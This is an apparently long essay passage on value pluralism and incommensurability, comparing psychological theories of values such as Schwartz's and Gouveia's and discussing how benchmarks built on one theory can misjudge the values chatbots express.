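Pluralists need to explain how people can choose between different values, especially if some of those values are incommensurable, meaning they have no common scale. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, complains that philosophers use the term for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* applies it to options, calling two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

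The small-improvement argument is meant to show that two options may not be equally good even if neither is better. Joseph Raz's example is a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist.

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original legal career.
3. The legal career with the higher salary is still not better than the musical one.
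4. If the two original careers were equally good, any improvement to one would make it better than the other.
5. So the two original careers are not equally good.

The fourth step is that if *A* and *B* are equally good and *A⁺* is better than *A*, then *A⁺* is better than *B*. This holds for ordinary measurements. For example, if two people are exactly the same height and one puts on thicker shoes, that person is now taller.

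The simplest reply is that one career is better, or they are equally good, and the person doesn't know which. This is often true, because nobody can foresee thirty years of work. But people can find it just as hard to rank two finished careers they know in detail, so ignorance probably doesn't explain every case.

Parfit replied that the careers are roughly equal. He imagined a novelist and a poet competing for a literary prize, with neither less deserving than the other. A slightly better poet would not necessarily be better than the novelist. Parfit thought such comparisons would remain imprecise even if people knew all the facts.

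Ruth Chang proposes that some options are on a par, which she considers a fourth way of comparing two things, alongside better, worse and equal. Mozart and Michelangelo, for example, were creative in such different fields that neither seems more creative than the other, but they don't seem exactly equal either. Chang asks us to imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. If a small difference in skill can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. This assumption about small differences is open to doubt, because similar reasoning seems to prove that removing grains one at a time never turns a heap of sand into anything else.

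John Broome and others argue that "better than" is merely vague. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't help. In the same way, it may be indeterminate whether the legal career is better than the musical one. *The small improvement argument* (2008) claims that the argument in its title can't distinguish incomparability from this kind of vagueness. Broome went further and argued that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* casts doubt on his reasoning, and several philosophers have offered counterexamples to a principle his reasoning depends on. The more modest claim, that vagueness could explain the examples, is attractive because everyone already accepts that many words are vague.

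Two things can have different strengths without being incommensurable. Mozart and his less gifted rival Salieri were both better composers than the sculptor Rodin. Yet Rodin was clearly a better artist than Salieri, even if nobody can rank Rodin against Mozart. So pluralists can't assume that a difference in kind always rules out comparison.

People can still choose sensibly between options they can't rank. Sen argued that a choice is justified as long as no alternative is better, which permits either career. But someone could switch from law to music, then to a slightly worse legal career, and end up much worse off by repeating this pattern, even though the rule permits each switch. One reply is that careers reward commitment, so constant switching defeats the purpose of having a career.

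### Moral values and other values

A painting by Vermeer can be serene, which is an aesthetic value. Giving money to charity is morally good. Regular sleep is good for the person who gets it, which philosophers call prudential value. An act can have more than one kind of value, but the kinds are distinct, so someone can agree that a donation was morally good and doubt that it was good for the donor.

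Psychologists' lists tend to mix moral values with other kinds. Of Schwartz's ten values, benevolence and universalism are largely moral, while hedonism and stimulation are mostly about a pleasant or interesting life. Gouveia groups beauty with knowledge under supra-personal values. This mixing is reasonable in a theory of motives, since people pursue all these things and have to choose between them. But a low score for hedonism or a high score for achievement doesn't make someone morally better or worse. A test of moral judgment, such as the ETHICS dataset for language models, therefore measures something different from a test based on Schwartz's theory.

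Schwartz's opposition between self-enhancement and self-transcendence resembles the conflict between self-interest and morality, but it isn't the same, since someone may act immorally out of loyalty to friends. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century philosopher, thought that duty and self-interest rest on separate basic principles and can therefore conflict. Aristotle denied that they conflict, because he believed that acting virtuously is a large part of living well. Anyone who agrees with Aristotle will think that moral values also belong on the list of what is good for a person.

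### Three ideas of a definitive theory

Whether a theory of values could be definitive in the normative sense depends partly on what makes a moral claim true. Realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, the definitive theory is an accurate description of these truths, and a whole society can be wrong about them. Ross was a realist. *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory* quotes him as saying that the moral order is as much a part of the fundamental nature of the universe as the structure expressed in the axioms of geometry. Realists have to explain how people could discover these truths, and why people disagree about them far more than about geometry.

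Relativists believe that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a society or a person. On this view there is no single list of right values, but there could be an accurate account of each society's standards, and much of the evidence for it would come from surveys and fieldwork. Relativists have difficulty explaining how reformers can be right. If the standards of a slave-owning society settle what is right there, someone in that society who calls slavery wrong is mistaken.

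Constructivists believe that the right principles are those people would accept under suitable conditions. Rawls, for instance, asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. On this view, the definitive theory would specify these conditions and the principles people would accept under them. A survey could at most give hints, because real respondents know whether they are rich or poor. Critics ask what justifies the choice of conditions, since different conditions could lead to different principles.

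Pluralism is compatible with realism and doesn't imply relativism. A pluralist can believe that loyalty and honesty are both basic values and that racial purity is not a value at all. According to Weinstock's *Moral pluralism* (1998), pluralists, unlike relativists, think there are rational limits on what can count as a moral value.

### The ageing parent as a question about reasons

Someone deciding whether to leave a well-paid job to care for a parent can know what they want, what their relatives expect and how much money they would lose, and still ask what they have most reason to do.

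A hedonist would ask which choice would lead to more happiness for the child, and also for the parent if the question is a moral one. A desire theorist would ask what each of them would want if they understood what the next few years would be like. A daughter who has heard since childhood that she would be the one to give up work may sincerely want to, but her wish is weaker evidence that giving up work would be good for her than the same wish would be in someone who grew up with a real choice. An objective list theorist would weigh the work she would lose against the time with her parent, and would count both even if she dismissed one of them.

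Ross named the relation of child to parent as one that can ground a prima facie duty. Gratitude is another reason to care for a parent who made sacrifices, though it would be weaker if the parent had been neglectful. A promise never to leave the parent with strangers adds a duty of fidelity. But the person may also have children who depend on the salary. Ross would tell them to consider all of this and judge which duty is most pressing, without expecting a calculation to replace that judgment.

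Jean-Paul Sartre described a pupil with a similar choice during the Second World War, between joining the Free French Forces in England and staying with his mother, who needed him. Even if neither option was better, it doesn't follow that he might as well have tossed a coin. The person with the job could use the small-improvement argument to check whether their options are equally good. If the employer offered another £500 a year and the decision remained just as hard, the original options probably weren't equally good.

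Some people would find it offensive even to compare the care of a parent with £25,000 a year. Raz considered someone offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month, and suggested that refusing to put a price on companionship is part of being capable of it. He didn't mean that companionship is worth more than money, and he thought people who choose the money need not be acting against reason. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson describes a person who can save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship. She thinks the person should ask what they owe to their mother and to their friend, not which of the two is worth more.

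A chatbot might tell the person with the ageing parent, "Most people in your position keep working." This may be true, but it is a reason to keep working only if something else is also true, for example that most of those people found hired care worked well. If the chatbot said, "You promised her you'd be there," it would be giving a reason directly, though the parent might gladly release the person from the promise.

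## Whether evidence could make one theory definitive

Psychologists have measured values with questionnaires since at least 1931, and no theory has become the one that everybody uses. That could simply mean that the research is unfinished. But there is also an argument that no theory has earned that position:

1. Psychologists, sociologists, economists and philosophers define values differently.
2. Within a discipline, several lists of values fit the data.
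3. No neutral test ranks the theories for every purpose.
4. So no theory of human values is definitive.

The premises describe current research, so the argument shows at most that no theory is definitive yet. Whether one could become definitive depends on which premises new evidence could overturn.

### Different definitions or different subjects

Theories of values may differ without conflicting, just as a geologist's map of a city and a bus company's map can both be correct. If economists study choices, psychologists study goals and philosophers study what is worth wanting, each field could have its own definitive theory.

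A psychologist may find that most people care about power, while a philosopher thinks power is worth nothing in itself. Both can be right, because the psychologist is studying what Steinert calls valuing and the philosopher is studying value.

Steinert compares psychology, sociology, anthropology and philosophy in pairs and finds a good deal of agreement. Psychologists and sociologists both tend to treat values as abstract goals that apply across situations, and both think people adapt their values to social and economic change. Psychologists and anthropologists both explain values as responses to problems that every society has to solve. Stanciu finds much the same idea in the theories of Kluckhohn and Strodtbeck, Klages and Schwartz, though these theories disagree about what the possible solutions are, how many there are and how they are related.

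Some of the agreement between theories is only verbal. Psychologists and anthropologists both say that values form a hierarchy, but Rokeach meant that each person gives some values more weight than others, while Dumont meant that a higher value contains its opposite. A survey of people's rankings could confirm Rokeach's claim without supporting Dumont's. Steinert finds a similar problem with virtues. Rokeach's list of values includes courage, which philosophers usually call a virtue. They do so because "courageous" describes a person or an action, whereas a value term such as "unjust" typically describes a state of affairs.

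The phrase "theory of value" has more than one meaning. Chan, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *The multiple values of nature show the lack of a coherent theory*, use it for a theory that identifies which of several outcomes is better. Schwartz's theory instead describes people's priorities without judging them. Chan and colleagues introduce 13 articles on how people value nature, and report that only one engaged with a theory of value in their sense. That article rejected part of the economists' utility theory. Chan and colleagues suggest that existing theories can't account for the many ways people value nature, and perhaps not for value in any context. The fact that only one article engaged with such a theory is weak evidence for this, because researchers can ignore a theory without thinking it false, and may not need one to interview Scots about restoring peat bogs, for example.

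The map analogy works less well within psychology, where researchers offer rival definitions of what they take to be the same thing. *Ecological values theory* mentions psychologists who explain values by social norms, others who use evolutionary fitness, and a few who locate values in the environment, as properties of objects and events. It proposes instead that values are constraints an ecosystem places on what can be done within it. By that definition, asking people to rate their guiding principles would measure values indirectly at best.

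The disciplines can also conflict when someone wants a single answer. Suppose the person with the ageing parent rates benevolence above achievement on a questionnaire but keeps the well-paid job and hires a carer. The psychologist's record and the economist's are both accurate. But if a friend asks whether family or career matters more to this person, the questionnaire suggests family and the choice may suggest career. More data of either kind won't establish which one the friend should rely on.

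So the objection is partly right, but it does little to help anyone who wants one theory for all purposes. If the disciplines study different things, evidence could at most establish one definitive theory of goals, another of choices, and so on.

### Two descriptions of the same answers

The second premise, that even good data can fail to eliminate all but one list, follows from the way researchers find values in questionnaire answers. They look for a few underlying factors that would explain why people who rate one item highly tend to rate another highly. The link between an item and a factor is its loading. If the factors are uncorrelated, multiplying two items' loadings on each factor and adding the products gives the correlation that the factors predict between the items.

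Suppose people rate the importance of helping relatives and of helping strangers. A researcher proposes two factors, family loyalty and concern for humanity. Helping relatives has loadings of 0.8 and 0.2 on them, and helping strangers has 0.2 and 0.8. The predicted correlation is

$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$$

Now draw the two factors as the axes of a graph, with each item as a point, and turn the axes by 45 degrees. An item with loadings *a* and *b* on the old axes has these loadings on the new ones:

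$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{b-a}{\sqrt{2}}$$

| | Family loyalty | Concern for humanity | First new factor | Second new factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping relatives | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.71 | −0.42 |
| Helping strangers | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Before rounding, the predicted correlation is now 0.50 − 0.18, which is 0.32 again. But both items load equally on the first new factor, which one might call kindness, and with opposite signs on the second, which contrasts strangers with relatives. The first researcher found two separate values, but a colleague with the same answers can report one shared value and one conflict.

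The same is true with fifty items, because turning the axes doesn't move the items relative to one another. Researchers usually choose the position in which each item loads strongly on one factor and weakly on the rest, which makes the results easier to read. That convention would favour the first description here, but people's values might not be organised in the way that is easiest to read.

Outside evidence can make one description more attractive. Suppose a film about a famine led viewers to care more about strangers and no more about relatives. The first researcher could say that the film mainly increased concern for humanity. The second would have to say that it increased kindness and also shifted that kindness towards strangers. The first account is simpler, but the second still fits the evidence.

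Evidence can still rule out some theories, though it often leaves more than one possible. Rotation doesn't change the number of factors, so data can show that a theory has too few. Data can also contradict a predicted arrangement, as when benevolence and universalism appeared in the wrong order on Schwartz's circle.

The number of values researchers can tell apart also depends on the questions they ask, even within versions of the same theory. Davidov and others had merged three pairs of Schwartz's values, which left seven. In *Testing the discriminant validity of Schwartz' portrait value questionnaire items*, Beierlein, Davidov and colleagues returned to those pairs. Using 33 items from an experimental questionnaire, and defining each value more narrowly, they could separate eleven values without merging any.

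Different theories can also fit the same data. In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, Paul Hanel, Lukas Litzellachner and Gregory Maio put Schwartz's 19 values and Gouveia's six on a single map. Schwartz's four broad groups appeared roughly where his theory puts them. Gouveia's values also nearly matched the arrangement his theory predicts, except that existence and promotion swapped places. Some values in the two theories are nearly equivalent, such as Gouveia's normative values and Schwartz's tradition, which had a correlation of 0.71. The fit was fairly poor, though, and when the researchers mapped Gouveia's values alone, his division between survival and thriving needs was less clear.

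### A psychologist's scale and a sociologist's

It would be more impressive if each of the two theories fitted data collected for the other. Borg, Hermann and colleagues, in *Do the PVQ and the IRVS Scales for Personal Values* (2019), tried this with Schwartz's circle and Klages's three dimensions. As part of a survey on crime prevention, more than 3,000 residents of Mannheim in Germany answered the short form of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire and a scale that the sociologist Dieter Hermann had developed from the tradition of Klages's research.

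Borg and colleagues analysed both Schwartz's questionnaire and Hermann's by looking for dimensions, as Klages's followers do, and by drawing maps, as Schwartz's do. When they extracted three dimensions from the answers to Schwartz's questionnaire, they got Klages's three, and when they extracted four, they got Schwartz's four broad groups. The usual statistical criteria favoured four or five dimensions over three. Hermann's questionnaire gave similar but less stable dimensions, and its religious items formed a separate dimension however the researchers varied the set of items.

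The maps were more consistent. Both questionnaires produced almost the same circle, as did the values from both combined. The circle for Hermann's questionnaire could even be divided into three sectors that matched Klages's dimensions. Before comparing two maps, Borg and colleagues rotated, flipped and resized one to match the other, because they regard the differences this removes as "meaningless (i.e., not data-based)". This is the same freedom as in the example of relatives and strangers.

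Klages's and Schwartz's theories also conflict less than they first appear to. Klages's realists rate all values highly, and they can do so even if some values oppose each other, as Schwartz holds, because Schwartz measures priorities relative to each person's average rating. If someone rates tradition 6 and stimulation 5, Klages would count both as high. Schwartz would compare them with the person's average of 5.5, putting tradition half a point above it and stimulation half a point below. This person can be a realist in Klages's sense and still have the priorities that Schwartz's circle allows.

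Borg and colleagues conclude that both questionnaires are valid for either theory but that the circle fits both better. The evidence for this is quite good, at least for one German city. Their team included Hermann as well as Wolfgang Bilsky, who had worked with Schwartz on the early versions of his theory. But specialists had first sorted Hermann's items into Schwartz's categories and dropped four they couldn't agree on, which probably made the remaining items a little easier to fit on the circle.

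The evidence supported the list of values less well than the circle. Hermann's items added peace of mind, which fitted the circle easily, and religion, which fitted worse than any other value. Borg and colleagues consider it an advantage that the circle can take in new values without changing its structure. But this is also a reason to doubt that any list is complete, because a theory that can accommodate whatever new values are found does little to show which ones are missing.

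### Seven questionnaires and 271 students

One way to choose between two theories that describe the same answers is to test which better predicts something else. Hanel and colleagues gave seven instruments to 271 psychology students at Cardiff University. Besides Schwartz's and Gouveia's questionnaires, they used an updated version of the Vernon and Allport survey, Rokeach's list, Inglehart's materialism questions, Hofstede's survey and the social value orientation task, in which people divide points between themselves and a stranger. Their choices show whether they are cooperative, self-interested or competitive.

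Only three of the seven reached the final comparison. The Vernon and Allport survey, Inglehart's questions and Hofstede's survey had low reliability, meaning that answers to questions meant to measure the same thing didn't agree well enough. Hofstede's survey may have done badly because it is designed to compare countries, not people. The researchers dropped Rokeach's list because its scores overlapped too much to separate their effects.

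They then tested how well the remaining instruments predicted helping others, mental health and environmentally friendly behaviour. The table gives the adjusted R², the share of the differences between students that an instrument accounts for, corrected for its number of scores.

| Instrument | Helping others | Mental health | Environmental behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's 19 values | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
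| Gouveia's six values | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Social value orientation | Below 0.01 | Below 0.01 | 0.02 |

Schwartz's questionnaire was the best predictor of all three outcomes. In the main analysis, adding Gouveia's values to it made no significant difference, whereas adding Schwartz's values to Gouveia's improved every prediction. However, when the researchers kept only the values that correlated with an outcome on their own, one of Gouveia's values improved the prediction of helping.

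These results apply to a narrow group. The 236 students in the final analysis were all studying psychology at one university. Their average age was about 20, and 212 were women. The ranking might well be different among retired farmers, who have other occasions to help people or protect the environment.

The wording of the questions may also have favoured Schwartz's theory. His questionnaire asks students whether they resemble someone who thinks it important to care for nature, and the environmental measure asks how often they do things like turning off unused lights. Both are self-reports on nearly the same subject. Hanel and colleagues acknowledge that such overlaps could explain part of the result. This overlap matters because caring for nature was the value most closely linked to environmental behaviour, with a correlation of 0.48.

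The mental health result supports Schwartz's questionnaire more than his theory. The researchers had expected personal security to be among the best predictors, but its correlation with mental health was close to zero. The strongest correlation, 0.27, was with face, the concern for one's public image. Testing 19 scores raises the chance of finding some link, and correcting for the number of scores doesn't turn an unexpected link into a confirmed prediction. For environmental behaviour, by contrast, the researchers correctly predicted that caring for nature would matter most.

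### Other comparisons

Beckers, Siegers and Kuntz (2012), in *Congruence and Performance of Value Concepts in Social Research*, also found Schwartz's values more useful than Inglehart's postmaterialism and than self-expression values, a related measure by the political scientist Christian Welzel. Their 762 respondents came from a German online panel and varied more than the Cardiff students, although they were younger and better educated than Germans in general. Schwartz's values better explained attitudes to foreigners, sexual morality and end-of-life decisions. Ten values have more chances to explain such attitudes than one scale does, but the effects of individual values were also stronger.

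According to Beckers and colleagues, a difference in how well two measures predict is evidence about the underlying theories if the measures correlate weakly. If they correlate highly, they are measuring much the same thing, and the better predictor is probably just the better questionnaire. None of Schwartz's values correlated above 0.4 with either of the other measures, so researchers can't treat his measure as interchangeable with those two.

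Datler, Jagodzinski and Schmidt (2013) compared Schwartz's theory with Inglehart's in *Two theories on the test bench*. According to Hanel and colleagues' summary, Inglehart's measure was less reliable and had lower construct validity than Schwartz's, but it more consistently predicted outcomes such as church attendance, openness to immigration and life satisfaction.

Inglehart's measure may also have had an advantage. The version Hanel and colleagues cite, from Inglehart and Baker (2000), includes questions about the importance of God and about happiness, which very likely help to predict church attendance and life satisfaction. This is much the same problem as with Schwartz's questionnaire and caring for nature, except that here it favours Inglehart. It doesn't obviously explain the result for immigration.

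Hanel and colleagues summarise three more comparisons, with mixed results. In 2012 Lima found that Gouveia's values correlated slightly better than Schwartz's with what people did or intended to do. Ng and colleagues reported in 2007 that Schwartz's country-level values were related to international trade and Hofstede's were not. In the same year, Basabe and Valencia found that the country-level theories of Schwartz, Hofstede and Inglehart were about equally related to how peaceful a society is. Counting the earlier comparisons, Schwartz's theories did better more often than they did worse, which is a good reason to start with them when studying people. None of the comparisons involved language models, and the theories could rank differently for those.

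### A dispute about the test

Datler and colleagues' result raises the question of how a less reliable measure can predict better. A small calculation shows how. Suppose two questions each have a correlation of 0.3 with church attendance, and a researcher adds up the answers, giving both questions equal weight. If the questions have a correlation of *ρ* with each other, the correlation between the total and church attendance is

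$$r = \frac{0.3 + 0.3}{\sqrt{2 + 2\rho}}$$

*r* is about 0.32 if the questions have a correlation of 0.8, and about 0.42 if they are unrelated. The correlated pair is much more reliable by the usual standard because both questions seem to measure the same thing, but the second question adds little to the first. The unrelated pair predicts better because each question adds something new, although it is unclear what single value their total measures.

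Researchers who want to understand a value will therefore prefer the first pair, and those who only want to predict church attendance will prefer the second. Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, take up a dispute of this kind. They object to judging a measure solely by whether answers to its questions correlate, and do so in the same way in every country. They think it should be judged by how it relates to things outside it. They also think that patterns among countries are real even when they don't appear among individuals.

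Judging measures of values by what they predict favors Inglehart's, which does worse on internal consistency. That doesn't make the standard wrong, since a measure of values that predicts nothing would be of little use. But if prediction were the only test, a questionnaire about religion, income and age might do better than every theory of values without measuring values at all.

The choice of standard can exclude a theory from a comparison before anyone tests it. Hanel and colleagues dropped Inglehart's materialism questions for low reliability, so they never tested how well the questions predicted anything. Dropping unreliable measures is normal practice, but by Welzel and Inglehart's standard, low reliability was the wrong reason to exclude them.

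### What better evidence could settle

Stanciu goes further than the third premise, claiming that researchers can't judge objectively which of two value theories is more accurate. Stanciu makes this claim in a single sentence that cites Kaiser (2024), *The idea of a theory of values and the metaphor of value-landscapes*, and as it stands the claim is too strong. Hanel and colleagues tested which questionnaire best predicted three outcomes, and others can check the result by repeating the test. Stanciu's own study couldn't rank its three theories because the German surveys it used asked different people about each one.

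Which theory predicts better can depend on the behavior being predicted. Suppose one theory accounts for 20% of the differences in how people vote and 5% of the differences in what they give to charity, while another accounts for 10% and 15%. A party strategist should use the first theory, and a fundraiser should use the second. Weighting voting and giving equally produces a tie, and any other weighting needs a reason from outside the data.

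But the weights would stop mattering if one theory did best on every outcome. The Cardiff results are a small example, since Schwartz's questionnaire came first on all three outcomes. A more convincing test would cover many countries and use records of behaviour instead of self-reports. Researchers with no theory to defend would choose the outcomes, and each theory would get the same number of questions. If one theory did best on nearly all the outcomes, the third premise would be false, at least for predicting behaviour. No comparison so far comes close to showing this, but nothing rules it out.

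Evidence could weaken the second premise too. As the rotation example shows, questionnaire answers alone aren't always enough to choose between two descriptions, but experiments and long-term studies can make one of them increasingly hard to defend. Schwartz's two broad oppositions are already much better supported than his exact list of ten values.

The first premise is different, because a definition is partly a decision about what to study. A theory that predicted voting, saving and charity better than all its rivals would still be a theory of personal goals. A sociologist studying what standards a village applies to its members would have no reason to use it, nor would a philosopher asking whether those standards are good.

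## What a benchmark built on one theory leaves out

A mathematics exam with only algebra questions may measure algebra accurately, but it is a poor measure of geometry. Testing specialists call this problem construct underrepresentation: a test covers only part of what it is supposed to measure. The psychologist Samuel Messick counted it as one of the two main threats to construct validity.

A narrow benchmark can still be a good one. If it is presented as a measure of Schwartz's ten values in chatbots, it doesn't need to cover patience, but a benchmark presented as a measure of chatbots' values in general should, if patience is a value and chatbots express it.

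### Missing values, merged values and machine values

A theory can omit some values, as Schwartz's omits patience. If a chatbot advises someone to wait a year before quitting a job, his theory has no dimension for scoring the patience in that advice.

Some values appear only as part of a broader category, as honouring parents is part of Schwartz's conformity. Suppose a test has ten conformity items, one about parents and nine about politeness and obedience. A model that favours politeness and obedience in all nine, but tells people to ignore their parents' wishes, can still score 0.9 for conformity. That score may be fair for conformity, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know about respect for parents.

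Other values matter mainly for machines. A chatbot's replies can vary in how much they defer to the company that trained it and in how carefully they stay neutral between its users. Researchers writing a questionnaire for people have no reason to ask about either. Designers could count deference to a developer as conformity, but it is unclear what impulse a chatbot restrains when it accepts a correction.

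Merged values are the easiest to recover because designers can report the relevant items separately. To add a missing value, someone has to think of it or find it in real conversations, then write new items for it.

### How an omission can reverse a ranking

Suppose a test scores two models, M and N, from 0 to 1 on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, the five categories of the original Moral Foundations Theory.

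| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | Average of care and fairness | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| N | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

A benchmark that covers only care and fairness ranks model M first, while one that covers all five moral foundations ranks model N first, even though the models' scores on each foundation are the same.

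Leaving a category out of an average has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. Let *w* be the combined weight of care and fairness, and divide the rest equally among the other three. M averages 0.30 on those three and N averages 0.60, so M comes first when

$$0.85w + 0.30(1-w) > 0.70w + 0.60(1-w)$$

which is true whenever *w* is more than two thirds. The five-category average sets *w* at 0.4, and the two-category average sets it at 1.

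Designers who think that sanctity and authority have nothing to do with morality can defend giving them zero weight. That is a normative claim, which others can dispute if the designers state it. Designers can also give a value such as loyalty zero weight without a reason, because they never thought of it.

Publishing separate scores instead of an average would remove the reversal but not the omission. A religious charity choosing between M and N by their care and fairness scores would still not know that M scores 0.2 for sanctity.

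The omission would do little harm if the five scores usually rose and fell together, because a model's care and fairness scores would then predict the other three. For M and N that prediction would be wrong, since M scores higher than N on care and fairness but lower on the rest. We would have to test real models to find out how often they differ in this way.

### Confucian, African and religious values

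A list of values is more likely to omit a value that none of its writers hold. In the 1980s Michael Bond, a psychologist in Hong Kong, and a group of colleagues called the Chinese Culture Connection tested this by asking Chinese scholars which values were fundamental to Chinese people. They turned the answers into a 40-item questionnaire and gave it to students in 22 countries.

The country averages formed four dimensions. Three correlated with dimensions Hofstede had already found. The fourth, which included persistence, thrift and a sense of shame, correlated with none of his, and he later added a version of it as long-term orientation. He could not have noticed this gap from his original data, which came from IBM employees.

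Classical texts also contain values that fit modern categories poorly. In the *Analects*, Confucius complains that people think filial piety means feeding their parents, when they feed their dogs and horses too. He says the difference is reverence. He also allows a child to object gently when a parent is about to do wrong. Filial piety in this sense fits poorly under benevolence, because it requires more than concern for a parent's welfare, and under conformity, because it involves more than obedience.

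Ubuntu, an ethic from southern Africa, is often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other people. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz interprets it as valuing harmonious relationships, in which people share a way of life and care about one another. Suppose three brothers take turns looking after their mother instead of leaving it to one of them. She may be no better fed or nursed, so a score for her welfare would stay the same, but by Metz's account the family's relationships have improved.

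Schwartz's definition of tradition combines respect for the customs of one's culture and those of one's religion, but the two can conflict. A woman who leaves her parents' religion for another may be very devout but have little respect for the customs she grew up with. A middling score for tradition would hide both her faith and her break with her family.

### Story morals outside the ten values

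One way to look for missing values is to collect what people write without being given a list. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, took plot summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries and used machine translation to make each available in 14 languages. For each version, three people who spoke the language and lived in a matching region wrote the moral of the story, producing 588 morals in total. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash together wrote another 392.

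Two language models then each compared every moral with short definitions of Schwartz's ten values and marked each value as present or absent. One was an OpenAI model, identified as GPT-4o in the main text and o4-mini in the appendix, and the other was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the share of morals in which each model found none of the ten values.

| Annotator | Morals written by people | Morals written by models |
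|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model | 35.9% | 2.6% |
| Gemini | 4.8% | 0.1% |

The last figure can't be exactly right if it is a share of 392 morals, because one moral would be 0.3%, but it is close to zero either way.

According to the first annotator's labels, a benchmark built on Schwartz's categories could score nearly all the lessons the models wrote but not more than a third of those people wrote. It would therefore compare nearly all the models' lessons with only the human lessons that fit the theory.

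However, a moral that expresses none of the ten values may not express a value at all. For a Korean novel, one reader wrote "Fate always finds you" and another "Fate takes strange paths", while GPT-4o wrote about love and self-sacrifice. A remark about fate is more a belief about how life goes than a value, and a theory of values may not need a category for it. The gap therefore has at least two possible explanations. People may draw lessons outside Schwartz's list, and models may state recognisable values more explicitly than people do. The percentages don't distinguish between these explanations.

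The annotators' disagreement weakens the result further. The OpenAI model found no value in more than seven times as many of the human morals as Gemini did. The two agreed on 85.3% of all labels, but most labels were "absent", and they would have agreed on about 69% by chance, given how often each marked a value as present.

Security accounts for much of the difference. The OpenAI model assigned it to 17.3% of the human morals and Gemini to 65.1%. The definition they used included safety, harmony, and the stability of society, relationships and the self, which can cover many lessons if read generously. Gemini even applied it to a moral about love and the desire for freedom having tragic consequences.

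So 35.9% is not a reliable estimate of how much Schwartz's theory misses. The direction of the gap is more reliable, because both annotators assigned no value to far more human morals than model morals. But both annotators were language models, and they may recognise values more easily in wording that models use. Wu and Piper warn against treating the labels as correct, and people would need to label the same morals to check them.

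The selection of human morals doesn't explain the gap. Wu and Piper replaced about 12% of them because they looked too much like AI writing, which could have removed the morals with the clearest values. But even if all of the replaced morals had expressed one of the ten values, keeping them would have lowered the OpenAI model's figure only from 35.9% to about 32%.

### Five values drawn from chatbots' own replies

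Researchers can also start from what the models write. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, adapted the lexical method that psychologists had used with dictionaries. They used a language model to identify the values behind existing collections of chatbot output. Removing duplicates and near-synonyms left 123 values, including equity, punctuality and being "user-centered".

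They then tested 33 models, each under a neutral instruction and under 20 others that steered it towards particular values. Counting each pairing of model and instruction as a respondent gave 693 in all. Every respondent received 123 requests for advice, and another model rated how far the replies supported each value. Ye and colleagues looked for values whose ratings rose and fell together, dropped some that fitted poorly, and arrived at five factors. The table shows which value in Schwartz's theory each factor correlates with most strongly.

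| Factor | Some of the values in it | Strongest link among Schwartz's ten | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | Benevolence | 0.65 |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | Security | −0.78 |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | Security | 0.62 |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, achievement | Achievement | 0.66 |
| Rationality | Objectivity, evidence, logic | Universalism | 0.47 |

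Four of the factors fairly closely resemble parts of Schwartz's theory. Risk-taking against security, for instance, looks much like his opposition between openness to change and conservation. Rationality is the best candidate for a value his list leaves out. A chatbot's advice to compare the costs of three care homes before deciding reflects a concern for evidence, which is not the main focus of any of the ten values.

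Ye and colleagues compared their system with Schwartz's on three measures, including how well each system's categories explained the ratings and how well its scores predicted which of two models was safer, according to an existing safety benchmark.

| Measure | Five factors | Schwartz's four groups | Schwartz's ten values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the ratings (CFI, higher is better) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
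| Error of fit (RMSEA, lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Choosing the safer model | 87% ± 9 | 81% ± 15 | 74% ± 16 |

In the third test, they trained a model towards a target profile of values, once with their five factors and once with Schwartz's ten values. The five-factor version scored slightly better on harmlessness (−1.26 against −1.40) and almost the same on helpfulness (2.16 against 2.13).

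These results favour the new system, though not by much. Researchers usually want a CFI of at least 0.9, so none of the three structures fits well, and on the other measure of fit the five factors do slightly worse. The ranges for the safety predictions overlap. Oddly, Schwartz's four groups predicted safety better than his ten more detailed values. A longer list of scores can make predictions worse when there are few models to learn from, and this would have put the ten values at a disadvantage against the five factors too.

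A more serious problem is that Ye and colleagues designed both the system and the tests. For the test of fit, they used another language model to sort their own value words into Schwartz's categories by similarity of meaning. The test therefore measured how well Schwartz's structure fit ratings of words he didn't choose, such as "multilateralism". In a fairer test, researchers with no stake in either system would use items from both.

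The new system also leaves values out. Its five factors contain 92 values, including work-life balance, accessibility and neutrality but not family, loyalty or religious faith. It would probably capture more than Schwartz's theory if a chatbot told the person with the ageing parent to weigh the evidence calmly, but less if the chatbot reminded them what they owed their mother. Ye and colleagues also worked only in English, so they were unlikely to list a value that chatbots express mainly in Korean or Arabic.

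### Twenty-five models on a map with two axes

*The Economist* gave the World Values Survey to 25 AI models for "AI models' values are very different from most people's", published on 25 June 2026. It placed the models on the survey's map of countries, whose axes run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression.
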